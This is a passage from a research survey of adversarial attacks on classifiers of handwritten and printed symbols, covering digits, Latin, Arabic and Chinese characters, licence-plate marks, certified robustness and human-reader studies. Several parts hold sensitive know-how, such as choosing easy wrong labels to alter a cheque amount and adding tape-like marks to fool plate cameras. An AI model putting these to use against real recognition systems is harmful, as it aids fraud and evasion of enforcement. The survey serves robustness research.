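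Pretraining made little difference when Kunhardt and colleagues took networks trained on one dataset and trained them further on the other. Pretraining on photographs changed $R$ for digits from 0.521 to 0.503 for LeNet and from 0.313 to 0.321 for the fully connected network, but didn't change it significantly for ResNet50. Pretraining on digits raised $R$ for photographs from 0.097 to 0.109 for LeNet but lowered it for the other two networks. No change exceeded 0.025, while the gap between digits and objects was at least 0.27. A network doesn't seem to keep the robustness it had on digits once it learns to recognise objects.

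### How far the result goes

Kunhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, is not strong. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts. It was 74.6% at ε = 0.05, 12.8% at 0.09 and 2.4% at 0.11. Assuming a starting accuracy of 99%, the full set of figures gives an $R$ of roughly 0.21 to 0.23, less than half the values for LeNet and ResNet50. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the one-step attack probably made the digits look much more robust than they were.

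The order probably stays the same, because the estimate of 0.21 is still above every value for CIFAR-10, and a stronger attack could only lower those values too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) also suggests this. It reports running the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack for 2,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, because earlier work had found MNIST harder to attack. The attacks still succeeded on 100% of images for every network, so MNIST was harder only in the sense that the attacker had to make a larger change.

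Ten digits are also a favourable sample of symbols, because no two look as alike as a capital I and a lower-case l, and the experiment doesn't test letters. $R$ averages over all classes, so a few very fragile symbols could go unnoticed in a large alphabet.

The comparison also does not test the kind of change that makes symbols seem vulnerable. The fast gradient sign method slightly changes almost every pixel, whereas turning a 3 into a 5 requires large changes to a few. A network can resist faint noise and still be vulnerable to altered strokes. The finding that digits are more robust is therefore compatible with the claim that a few strokes can change a symbol.

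### Changing the pixels but keeping the label

If digits owe their robustness to high contrast, then making the pixel values in photographs more extreme should make them more robust, and softening digits should make them less so. Ding and colleagues tested both predictions in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They altered whole datasets while keeping the content recognisable, then trained and attacked new networks on each version. They used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images at every step and trains the network to classify the attacked versions correctly.

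For MNIST, they rounded pixels to black and white or blurred the edges of the strokes. For CIFAR-10, they pushed each colour value $x$ towards 0 or 1 with the formula

$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ the photograph is unchanged. At $p = 8$ a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and as $p$ goes to infinity every value except 0.5 becomes 0 or 1. The experiments also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28 by 28 pictures of clothing, and a version of it that keeps only the outlines. The budget was 0.3 for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST versions and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

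| Images | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blur | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $p = 8$ | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, all values 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
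| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

With $p = 8$, robust accuracy on photographs rises by 35 percentage points, while accuracy under ordinary training falls by less than two. The photographs still show the same objects, so the low robustness on CIFAR-10 can't be due only to the images showing objects. The outlines of clothing are stronger evidence, because the attack barely lowers the network's accuracy on them even though they are harder to recognise than the grey pictures. Outlines of shirts and shoes are not symbols in the usual sense, but they share the digits' near-binary pixels.

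Rounding explains the result for black-and-white images. A change of at most 0.3 can't move a pixel from 0 or 1 past 0.5, so a network that learns to round its input recovers the original exactly. The same change can move a blurred edge pixel from 0.4 past 0.5.

The result also depends on when the attack happens. Ding and colleagues treat the altered photographs as the originals, so the attack comes after the alteration. If an attacker changes a camera image before software applies the same formula to push its colours apart, the formula can amplify the attack. At $p = 8$, a change of 8/255 to a mid-grey value of 0.5 grows to 0.25. The experiment explains why images that start out black and white are easier to protect, but it does not show that converting photographs would protect them.

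The experiments contradicted two more general explanations. The first is that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. But when the researchers let attacks go beyond the valid range, robust accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.1% on black-and-white MNIST and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the most extreme version of CIFAR-10. The second is distance between classes. The counterexamples include three versions of MNIST that had the same measured distance but different robustness. Under attack, networks kept 91.3% of their answers on blurred digits, 94.6% on originals with reduced contrast and 98.6% on black-and-white digits with reduced contrast.

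A smaller network is also enough for black-and-white digits. A LeNet with an eighth of the usual number of channels reached 94.5% robust accuracy on them, but only 87.1% on the original digits. The full-size network scored slightly above 94.5% on the original digits.

### Robust accuracy on MNIST since 2017

The starting point for these comparisons is the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network reached 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Without adversarial training, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their best network reached 45.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

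The digit result held up well against later attacks of the same kind. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released a similar network and invited others to attack it. On the white-box leaderboard, the single-step attack left 96.36% accuracy and repeated projected gradient descent left 89.62%. By August 2021, after nearly four years of better attacks, accuracy had fallen only to 88.00%.

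Other kinds of attack were much more effective. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested five networks with many attacks. Within each category of attack, they counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Undefended, input rounded to black and white | 64% | 3% | 38% |
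| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, input rounded | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Adversarial training for an ℓ∞ budget made the network less robust than an undefended one when the attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount. The trained network had also appeared robust to ℓ2 changes largely because of the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues had found that fooling it took a median ℓ2 change of more than 5, but an attack that used only the network's answers, without gradients, reduced the median to 1.4.

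Schott and colleagues' method, "analysis by synthesis", trains a separate generative model for each digit and classifies an image according to which of the ten models best reproduces it. This gave better protection against ℓ2 and pixel attacks, but the version without rounding almost completely failed at the ℓ∞ budget. The second row of the table qualifies a claim in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that rounding the input makes an ordinary network similarly robust to Mądry and colleagues' network. The median ℓ∞ change needed to fool the two networks was the same, 0.34, but their accuracy at 0.3 differed by 24 percentage points.

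By 2020, larger networks and better training had considerably raised accuracy on digits under ℓ∞ attacks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports 96.34% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 99.26% on unmodified digits.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a program can prove that the classifier's answer stays correct under every change within the budget, has risen even more. A common proof method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds for every number in the network, layer by layer. The three-pixel classifier from the first section, with weights of −2, −2 and 5, gave a pale L a score of 0.8. With ε = 0.05, changes to the pixels can move that score by at most (2 + 2 + 5) × 0.05 = 0.45. The score is therefore at least 0.35, so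 the answer is always L. In a deep network, the intervals widen at each layer and often become too loose to prove anything, unless training keeps them narrow.

In 2019, Ding and colleagues used an early certification method that could guarantee only 62.3% accuracy on the original MNIST digits, but 97.0% on the black-and-white version. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached a certified accuracy of 93.98% on the original digits at a perturbation size of 0.3. Their network learns from the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher, while interval bounds keep it easy to verify. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 94.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. The teacher scored a similar 93.83% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first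 ten images within 1,000 seconds.

Robust accuracy is still far lower on photographs than on digits, even with a much smaller perturbation budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the same method from Melis and colleagues certifies 35.84% of images, and the best method in their comparison certifies 40.39%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget.

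Some published MNIST figures look higher, but they use budgets measured in ℓ2 distance instead of ℓ∞. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) cites 95.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports about 95%, also with an ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes up to 28 times as large in ℓ2 distance, enough to turn some digits into others. For this reason, Jacobsen and colleagues called MNIST "far from being solved" even while robust accuracy was rising.

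## Experiments on single letters: which fail first and what they turn into

Some pairs of handwritten letters cause many errors even without an attack. Nouri (2025), in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition*, trained a network on EMNIST letters and tested it on 20,720 images, of which it classified 92.5% correctly. It classified I as L 187 times and L as I 221 times, and G as Q 125 times and Q as G 51 times. These two pairs, out of 325 possible pairs, account for about 38% of all the errors. If the letters are equally common in the test set, the network classified more than a quarter of the Ls as I.

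Nouri blames the small size of the strokes that separate these letters. An I and an L share a long vertical stem, which doesn't help the network choose between them. Suppose the stem adds 10 to the logits of both letters and a clear foot adds 2 to the logit for L. The softmax depends only on differences, so L gets 88%, ignoring the other letters. If the writer lifts the pen early and the foot adds only 0.5, L drops to 62%. A slight slant in the stem could then change the answer to I. G and Q likewise share a round body and differ by a short bar or tail.

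The data adds to the difficulty. This version of EMNIST puts capital and small letters into one class, so the class L includes "l", which many people write as a plain vertical line, like a capital I. Cohen and colleagues also enlarged every character to fill its frame, which removed any clue from its size. For some of these images, no reader could find the right label from the shape alone. Cohen and colleagues found the same two confusable pairs with a network that works on the pixels themselves, while Nouri's receives maps of the edges in each image, so the edge maps are probably not the main cause. They trace the confusion of G and Q to the small letters g and q. Their network read only 65.5% of the Gs correctly, compared with 95.8% of the Os.

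### Printed letters in 3,124 fonts

Kataoka and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on the 26 printed capitals in 3,124 fonts from Google Fonts, using black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. The training and test sets had different fonts. A small network classified 95.7% of the test letters correctly. The researchers attacked the roughly 28,700 correctly classified letters with repeated steps of the fast gradient sign method, stopping when a letter was first misclassified. They call the number of steps the letter's defensibility. Every letter was misclassified within 32 steps.

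Pixels in this experiment run from −1 to 1, and each step changes a pixel by 0.02, which equals 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. So a letter that fails after 14 steps has changed by at most 0.14 per pixel on the usual scale, and the most resistant letters changed by at most 0.32. Rounding each pixel to black or white would therefore restore every original exactly. The experiment measures how grey smudges around the strokes affect the network, not how much of a letter someone would have to redraw. Kataoka and colleagues briefly tried to keep the attacked images purely black and white, but this often left stray black marks in the background.

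Decorative fonts tended to fail sooner than plain ones. An ornate A already differs from most other As and may lie close to H or R, so a few attack steps are enough to get it misclassified. Plain letters took many more steps and often turned into letters with quite different shapes, such as A into G or B into F. Attacked letters usually turn into similar ones, but this pattern is weakest for the letters that are hardest to attack.

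Most letters had a median defensibility between about 15 and 25 steps. E had the lowest median, although the network read clean Es well enough. Kataoka and colleagues saw no clear link between a letter's accuracy before the attack and its defensibility, but they judged this from a plot and give no correlation coefficient. The result is plausible because accuracy counts how many images are on the correct side of the network's boundaries, while defensibility measures how far they are from the nearest boundary. The network can therefore read almost every E correctly even if those Es are close to the boundary with F.

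Defensibility varied little between fonts for N, V and X, but a lot for J, Q, T and W. Kataoka and colleagues also trained one network per letter to predict defensibility from the clean image. The predictions rose with the measured values, so a letter's shape carries information about its weakness. But they were often too high for fragile letters, which were rare in the training data. A type designer who relied on these predictions could overlook the letters that most need attention.

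### Why more Es turn into Fs than Fs into Es

The attack often worked much better in one direction than in the other. These are the numbers of images that changed from one letter to another:

| Pair | Images that changed | Images that changed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| E to F | 1,042 | 455 |
| A to R | 591 | 33 |
| H to F | 418 | 20 |
| T to F | 415 | 25 |
| B to E | 383 | 10 |
| L to U | 337 | 16 |

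If the letters were equally common, about 1,100 of each entered the experiment, and roughly nine in ten Es became F while about four in ten Fs became E. Kataoka and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that nearest neighbours need not be mutual. For example, the letter nearest to A may be R, while the letter nearest to R is K. The more common direction of change also has no simple link to the amount of ink, since turning E into F removes a bar and turning L into U adds a stroke.

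The researchers also report that it took an average of 14.2 steps to turn an E into an F and 20.6 to turn an F into an E. The attack only has to reach the boundary between the two answers, which need not lie halfway, so the numbers can differ even though the pixel distance between a given E and a given F is the same in both directions. If a typical E and a typical F were 34.8 steps apart on a straight line, the boundary would be 14.2 steps from the E. The network would then classify the midpoint image, with its half-grey bottom bar, as an F. This is only a rough picture because the averages come from different images.

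The most common wrong letter can also differ from the one with the lowest average number of steps. Changing O to Q took 17.0 steps on average, and changing B to H took only 11.4, even though O and Q look more alike. Each average includes only the images that became that wrong letter before any other. Suppose 90 out of 100 Bs become E after 20 steps, and the other 10, which are oddly drawn and already close to H, become H after 11. E is the easier target for an ordinary B, despite H's lower average. Likewise, the average of 20.6 steps from F to E excludes every F that turned into another letter first.

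### Generating letters that resist the attack

Kataoka and colleagues then tried to make the letters harder to attack. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, draws images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Once the generator could draw realistic letters, they replaced the discriminator with the letter classifier and kept the classifier's weights fixed. They then reversed the goal of an attack by training the generator to draw letters that the classifier recognised as easily as possible.

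They attacked 1,000 original and 1,000 generated images of each letter. Mean defensibility rose from 17.8 steps for the original images to 21.7 for the generated ones. It rose for every letter, and no generated image failed in fewer than 10 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean limit on the change per pixel rose from about 0.18 to 0.22.

Much of this gain may come from leaving out bad fonts. The generated letters look plain and much alike, and except for E, I, J and W, the best ones were hardly more resistant than the best originals. A comparison with one ordinary plain font would show whether the generated letters are better than a good existing design. The researchers also tested the letters on the same classifier that had guided the generator, so the letters may suit that network and offer less protection with another. They did not measure how easily people read the new letters, although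 readability limits any redesign of letters or road signs.

In an earlier version, the researchers trained the generator directly to get high scores from the network that predicts defensibility. It learned to draw As with noisy dots around the edge of the image. These were in effect adversarial examples against the predictor, which gave them high scores even though real attacks showed that their defensibility was low.

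### Arabic characters and missing budgets

Some Arabic letters differ only in their dots, so Arabic should be a demanding test of confusability. In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) tested five attacks on four small networks designed for phones and similar devices. One attack adds random noise, Pixle rearranges pixels, and Square changes square patches, guided by the network's output. The other two are the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which the researchers ran on a different network before passing the images to the four targets. The table gives accuracy on the Arabic characters of AHCD.

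| Network | No attack | Random noise | Pixle | Square | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 94.91% | 3.54% | 0.21% | 3.54% | 50.01% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.00% | 7.65% | 84.13% | 5.69% | 65.73% |
| ShuffleNet | 95.15% | 3.57% | 0.51% | 3.54% | 17.80% |
| MnasNet | 86.13% | 9.05% | 0.06% | 2.80% | 19.83% |

On a second dataset, the Arabic characters from a collection of Farsi handwriting, Pixle again reduced accuracy to almost nothing, between 0% and 5.4%. Random noise did less damage there, leaving accuracy between 25% and 46%. Accuracy under transferred PGD ranged from 4.0% for MnasNet to 85.2% for MobileNet.

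El Khayati and colleagues don't state a budget for any attack, such as how strong the noise was, how many pixels Pixle could move or how far PGD could change a pixel. They describe the changes as almost imperceptible, but they didn't test this with readers. Their success rates measure the relative loss of accuracy, so MobileNet's fall from 94.91% to 3.54% gives a success rate of 96.27%. Without a budget, this figure can't be compared with the results on digits.

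Several accuracies in the table are close to 1 in 28, which a network would score by always giving the same letter. The test set has 3,360 images of 28 letters, or 120 per letter if they are equally common. An accuracy of 3.57% corresponds to 120 correct images and 3.54% to 119, and four of the eight results for noise and Square match one of these. Random guessing would also get 120 right on average, but individual results would typically vary by about 11 images, so the networks probably gave one letter as the answer to almost every attacked image.

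An attack that finds a separate weakness in each image should push accuracy towards zero, as Pixle did. A collapse to one answer suggests either that the changes destroyed the letters or that the software prepared the attacked images differently from the clean ones. The result for random noise supports this suspicion, because weak noise largely cancels out. Oddly, the transferred one-step and PGD attacks both left SqueezeNet at exactly 65.73% and ShuffleNet at exactly 17.80%. Perhaps each PGD step was as large as the whole budget, which would make the two sets of images nearly identical.

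SqueezeNet on AHCD, with 84.13% accuracy, is the only case in which a network withstood Pixle. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that SqueezeNet may generalise better on simpler or cleaner data. But Pixle reduced it to 0% on the other dataset, and on AHCD it did almost as badly as the other networks under noise and Square. The other three networks also failed under Pixle on the same Arabic images, so the data alone can't explain the exception. An attack run with different settings, or one that stopped early, would produce the same number. Repeating the attack with a stated budget would show whether SqueezeNet really withstands it.

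The study reports only overall accuracy, so it can't show whether the networks mistook letters that differ only in their dots for each other. The networks seem easy to fool, but the study gives no evidence that the similarity of Arabic letters is the reason.

### Marks on licence-plate characters

Someone trying to fool a roadside camera can add tape or paint to a number plate much more easily than they can adjust every pixel. Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, simulated such additions on 1,057 characters cut from photographs of 160 Nepalese plates. The characters were the ten digits and the letters A, B and F. A network trained on this dataset reached 99.5% validation accuracy.

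The attack draws a horizontal line, a vertical line or a round spot in the darkest colour of the image. It starts with a thin line or small spot and tries every position, enlarging the mark until the network misreads the character. If several positions work, it keeps the one with the highest loss. The network read only 24% of the resulting images correctly.

All three kinds of mark produced similar errors. The most common were 0 read as B, 4 as A and 7 as 2, and most characters were prone to being misread as 8, A or B. The marks can only add dark areas, which may explain why characters were often mistaken for others with more strokes or closed loops. A was the hardest character to attack. The round spots that fooled the network changed the image least on 5 and 0, and most on 1. On average, spots fooled the network with smaller changes than lines did, and its confidence in the wrong answers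 was higher, at 68% compared with about 57% for lines.

Some of these successes may have changed the true label. A horizontal line through the middle of a 0 makes it look like an 8, and the attack allows lines up to half the height of the image. If the network reads such an image as an 8, the researchers count an error, but a person might read it the same way. EasyOCR, a widely used text reader, read only 29.2% of the altered images correctly. This is evidence that the attack transfers between models, if EasyOCR reads the clean characters well.

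Shrestha and colleagues also retrained the network on an even mix of clean characters and characters with random marks. The retrained network correctly read 99.74% of the earlier adversarial images, which had been built against the old network, and the researchers conclude that such systems can come close to 100% resilience. A more relevant test is their new attack on the retrained network. Its success rate fell from 75.9% to 22.0% for vertical lines, but only from 75.6% to 56.1% for horizontal lines and from 76.1% to 63.4% for spots. The sample is small, and the attacked set included the characters used for training.

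### Chinese characters and pen strokes

Chinese has thousands of characters, so a system that recognizes them has to tell many more pairs apart. In *Adversarial attack and defence on handwritten Chinese character recognition*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier attack on such a system. They found that PGD severely reduced a network's accuracy and that adversarial training recovered a significant part of it.

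Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, tested 3,755 Chinese characters alongside digits and Latin letters. Their networks receive the positions of the pen tip in writing order, as a tablet would record them, rather than a picture. Ordinary attacks shift these positions and leave a visibly shaky line. The proposed attack instead deletes the point that most supports the right answer and inserts a new one where support is weakest, halfway between two neighbouring points. It repeats this exchange, keeping the number of points constant, until the network misreads the character or a limit is reached.

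| Accuracy | Digits | Capitals | Small letters | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| PGD | 12.4% | 13.7% | 30.4% | 53.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.69% | 4.08% | 5.96% | 0.71% |
| Exchanging points | 25.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 29.2% |
| Exchanging points, a different type of network | 68.8% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 47.9% |

The PGD figures aren't comparable across the row because, with pen positions ranging from −1 to 1, the budget was 0.1 for digits and letters but 0.03 for Chinese. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that works. It almost always found one, both for the ten digits and for the 3,755 Chinese characters, so its success rate can't show which script is more fragile.

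The last row comes from a Transformer, a type of network, which the attacker never had access to. Here the Chinese characters did worst. The same network still read 93.0% of them under the Carlini–Wagner attack, because that attack's tiny changes exploit details of the network the attacker used. Exchanging points does more damage to other networks, probably because it disturbs the timing that all these networks rely on. Some characters failed after a single exchange, with almost no visible difference. More exchanges can cut corners off the strokes, however, and Tamura and colleagues have not yet tested how natural the results look to people.

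### Ordinary errors and errors under attack

A confusion matrix can show whether an attack exploits the same pairs that a network normally confuses. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, give such a matrix for an undefended MNIST network under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. The table lists the five most common errors that Nouri's network made on 14,000 clean digits and, for comparison, the share of misread digits that took the same wrong label in the attack by Zheng and colleagues.

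| Ordinary error | Images | Share under attack | Most common wrong label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 read as 8 | 12 | 4.5% | 5 (77.0%) |
| 4 read as 9 | 10 | 53.5% | 9 (53.5%) |
| 9 read as 4 | 10 | 47.5% | 4 (47.5%) |
| 5 read as 3 | 9 | 38.6% | 9 (39.1%) |
| 7 read as 2 | 8 | 15.4% | 3 (39.3%) |

With or without an attack, 4 and 9 are the pair most often confused, and the errors go both ways. But the most common single error without an attack, 3 read as 8, almost disappears under attack, when 3s are mostly read as 5. The networks differ, which may explain part of this change. The attack also keeps raising the loss after the first error, and a budget of 0.3 is far more than it takes to fool an undefended network, so the network's final answer can be a digit well beyond the nearest decision boundary. Kataoka and colleagues avoided this by stopping their attack at the first wrong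 letter.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attack reuses existing ink, so that a 7 becomes a curved 3 and a 0 becomes a 6. If so, the resulting digit should depend on what the attacker can change, as Tamura and colleagues found. In their experiments, 2 tended to become 7 when PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack shifted the pen positions, but 4 when their own attack exchanged points. The digits 1 and 5 were the hardest to attack by exchanging points, and 6, 8 and 9 were the easiest.

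Errors on photographs are similarly concentrated. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that a robust CIFAR-10 network under attack more often confuses classes with related meanings. With symbols, however, a designer can often see from the shapes which strokes separate the classes.

The matrix can help an attacker choose a wrong label that is easy to produce. It adds little for someone who has full access to the network and wants any wrong answer, since the gradient already leads to one. It is more useful when each query costs money or risks detection, because the attacker can build the matrix on a substitute network and then try the most common wrong label first. In the matrix by Zheng and colleagues, 33.0% of misread 1s became 7 and none became 9. Someone trying to raise the amount on a check from 100 would therefore probably find 700 easier to reach than 900, although a targeted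 attack might still produce a 9.

A defender can use a confusion matrix to decide which pairs to separate in training, but the matrix should come from attacked images, because errors on unattacked images give little warning that a 3 can become a 5. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) defines such a matrix, called an adversarial confusion matrix, with one column per true class. The errors in each column add up to that class's error rate under attack, and the class with the largest total is the weakest.

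The entries in a confusion matrix must be shares of all attacked images, including those the network still reads correctly. Suppose an attack makes a network misread 60 out of 100 Es, 55 of them as F, and 20 out of 100 Os, all as Q. As shares of all images, E to F is 55% and O to Q is 20%, so the defender should start with E and F. As shares of the errors alone, the figures are 92% and 100%, which would wrongly suggest protecting O first.

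## Studies with human readers

A confusion matrix counts a digit as misread when the model's output differs from the original label. This is correct only if the altered image still shows the original digit. If an attack turns a 3 into a clear 5, a model that outputs "5" is right. Symbols are prone to such changes, as the theory section showed, and only human readers can determine which symbol an altered image shows.

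### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people saw in an image. They altered 100 MNIST test digits without targeting any particular network, so they could test every model on the same images. Their ℓ0 method, described in the theory section, changes whole clusters of pixels. Their ℓ∞ method picks a digit that the original could plausibly become, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, finds the closest example of that digit, and moves every pixel towards it by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

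Forty people each read 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of readers agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Images | Size of the change | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| Automatic, ℓ0 | 25.9 pixels on average | 55% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
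| Hand-made, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

Every reader gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so ordinary labeling mistakes can't explain the changes. The jump from 26% to 88% for hand-made images probably has to do with contrast. At a budget of 0.3, a new stroke reaches only 30% of full ink and an unwanted old stroke keeps 70%. At 0.4, these become 40% and 60%, so the two strokes look almost equally dark. The automatic method succeeded much less often than the human editor at 0.4, which suggests that it understates how many digits can be turned into another valid digit within that budget.

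The 55% figure for the ℓ0 images needs correcting. Under the 70% rule, people kept the old label for 34 of the 100 images and reached no agreement on 18, which leaves 48 changed labels. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 under the same rule in the earlier version of the study, along with 14 changed labels, not 21, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The higher figures probably include every image whose most common answer changed. The study also collected few readings per image. Forty people each read 50 altered digits, which gives 2,000 readings for at least 300 images, or fewer than seven per image on average, so one person could often decide the result. The finding still holds, since even the lower count is 14 in 100.

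### How models read the new digits

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the images with changed labels. Each model classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The table shows how often each model gave the new label.

| Model | ℓ0 images | ℓ∞ images, 0.3 | ℓ∞ images, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against ℓ0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
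| Analysis by synthesis, input rounded | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The model that rounds its input has a robust accuracy of 60% by the usual measure at a budget of 0.4, but its answers matched people's on only 8% of the changed digits. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter the model's answer, even when it has altered people's. The 0.3 column covers only about 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images.

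All the defended models did worse than the undefended one, but this result depends on the choice of undefended network. The earlier version used a different undefended network, which scored 54% on the ℓ0 images and 0% on the ℓ∞ images, while the defended models had the same ℓ0 scores as in the table. Compared with that network, two of the five defences look slightly better on ℓ0 images.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence because it varies only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one design against ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network detected that a digit had changed, and even budgets below 0.1 had some effect. The harm from this training also extends to larger perturbations than the benefit does. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 had 6% robust accuracy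 at 0.3, yet it was already worse than an undefended network at detecting changes of 0.3 or more that altered a digit's label.

### What a certificate still proves

Tramèr and colleagues also tested the network with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, described in the theory section. On the 100 images generated automatically at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

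These scores follow almost directly from how often people gave an image a new label, which was 37% of the time for the automatic images and 88% for the hand-made ones. A network that always repeated the old label would therefore agree with people on about 63% and 12% of the images, respectively. Although 12% is close to the 10% expected from random guessing, the network gives the old label very consistently.

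The proof correctly shows that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within the budget can stop the network from answering with the original digit. That answer is wrong whenever the change makes people read the image as a different digit. Melis and colleagues' certified accuracy of 93.98% at a budget of 0.3 has the same limitation, though fewer digits change their label at that budget.

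Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks on the rotated and shifted copies mentioned in the theory section, which is called data augmentation. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of a small rotation and a shift, attacked each copy with 40 steps of PGD, and trained on the most damaging result. Training at budgets of 0.25 or more worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the budget gradually. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained without augmentation, but at large budgets they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

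### Altered digits that people still read correctly

Papernot and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. People read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They read 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, or about 112 of 784, and 71% when it had changed more.

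The successful attacks by Papernot and colleagues changed 32 pixels on average, more than the 25.9 that were enough to change the label in the study by Tramèr and colleagues. The two methods change different pixels. Papernot's attack picks the pixels with the most influence on one network and sets them to full ink, which leaves scattered specks that a reader can ignore. Tramèr's method copies pixels from a real digit of another class, so they join up into a stroke. On the small grid from the theory section, four black pixels can turn an F into an E by completing the bottom bar, but the same four spread around the image leave a slightly dirty F. A defender therefore can't judge from the number of changed pixels whether the label still holds.

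In Papernot's study, the attack may also have changed the true label of a small number of images. People recognised 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and read 95.3% correctly, so they saw the wrong digit in about 2%. For images below the threshold, the figures were 95% and 90%, which leaves about 5%, assuming that both are shares of all images. Some of the attack's apparent successes may therefore be images that look like another digit to people.

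Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this resemblance more directly. They showed 200 people 100 digits altered by Papernot's attack and asked which digit the machine had classified each one as, without allowing the original digit as an answer. Agreement with the machine was above chance for 89% of participants and 73% of images. The specks evidently carry some information about the wrong digit, but guesses made with the obvious answer ruled out are weak evidence about what people see. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argues that such agreement comes from educated guesses based on superficial features and a short list of options. In its experiments, agreement fell to near chance once it controlled for them.

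### Whether faint noise influences people

Human labels would be a poor standard for judging attacks if adversarial noise could change people's answers without adding a stroke. The best evidence comes from photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to stop further processing. People chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The noise changed each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255 and was designed to fool ten networks at once, each of which received the image through a filter that imitates the blur of the human eye.

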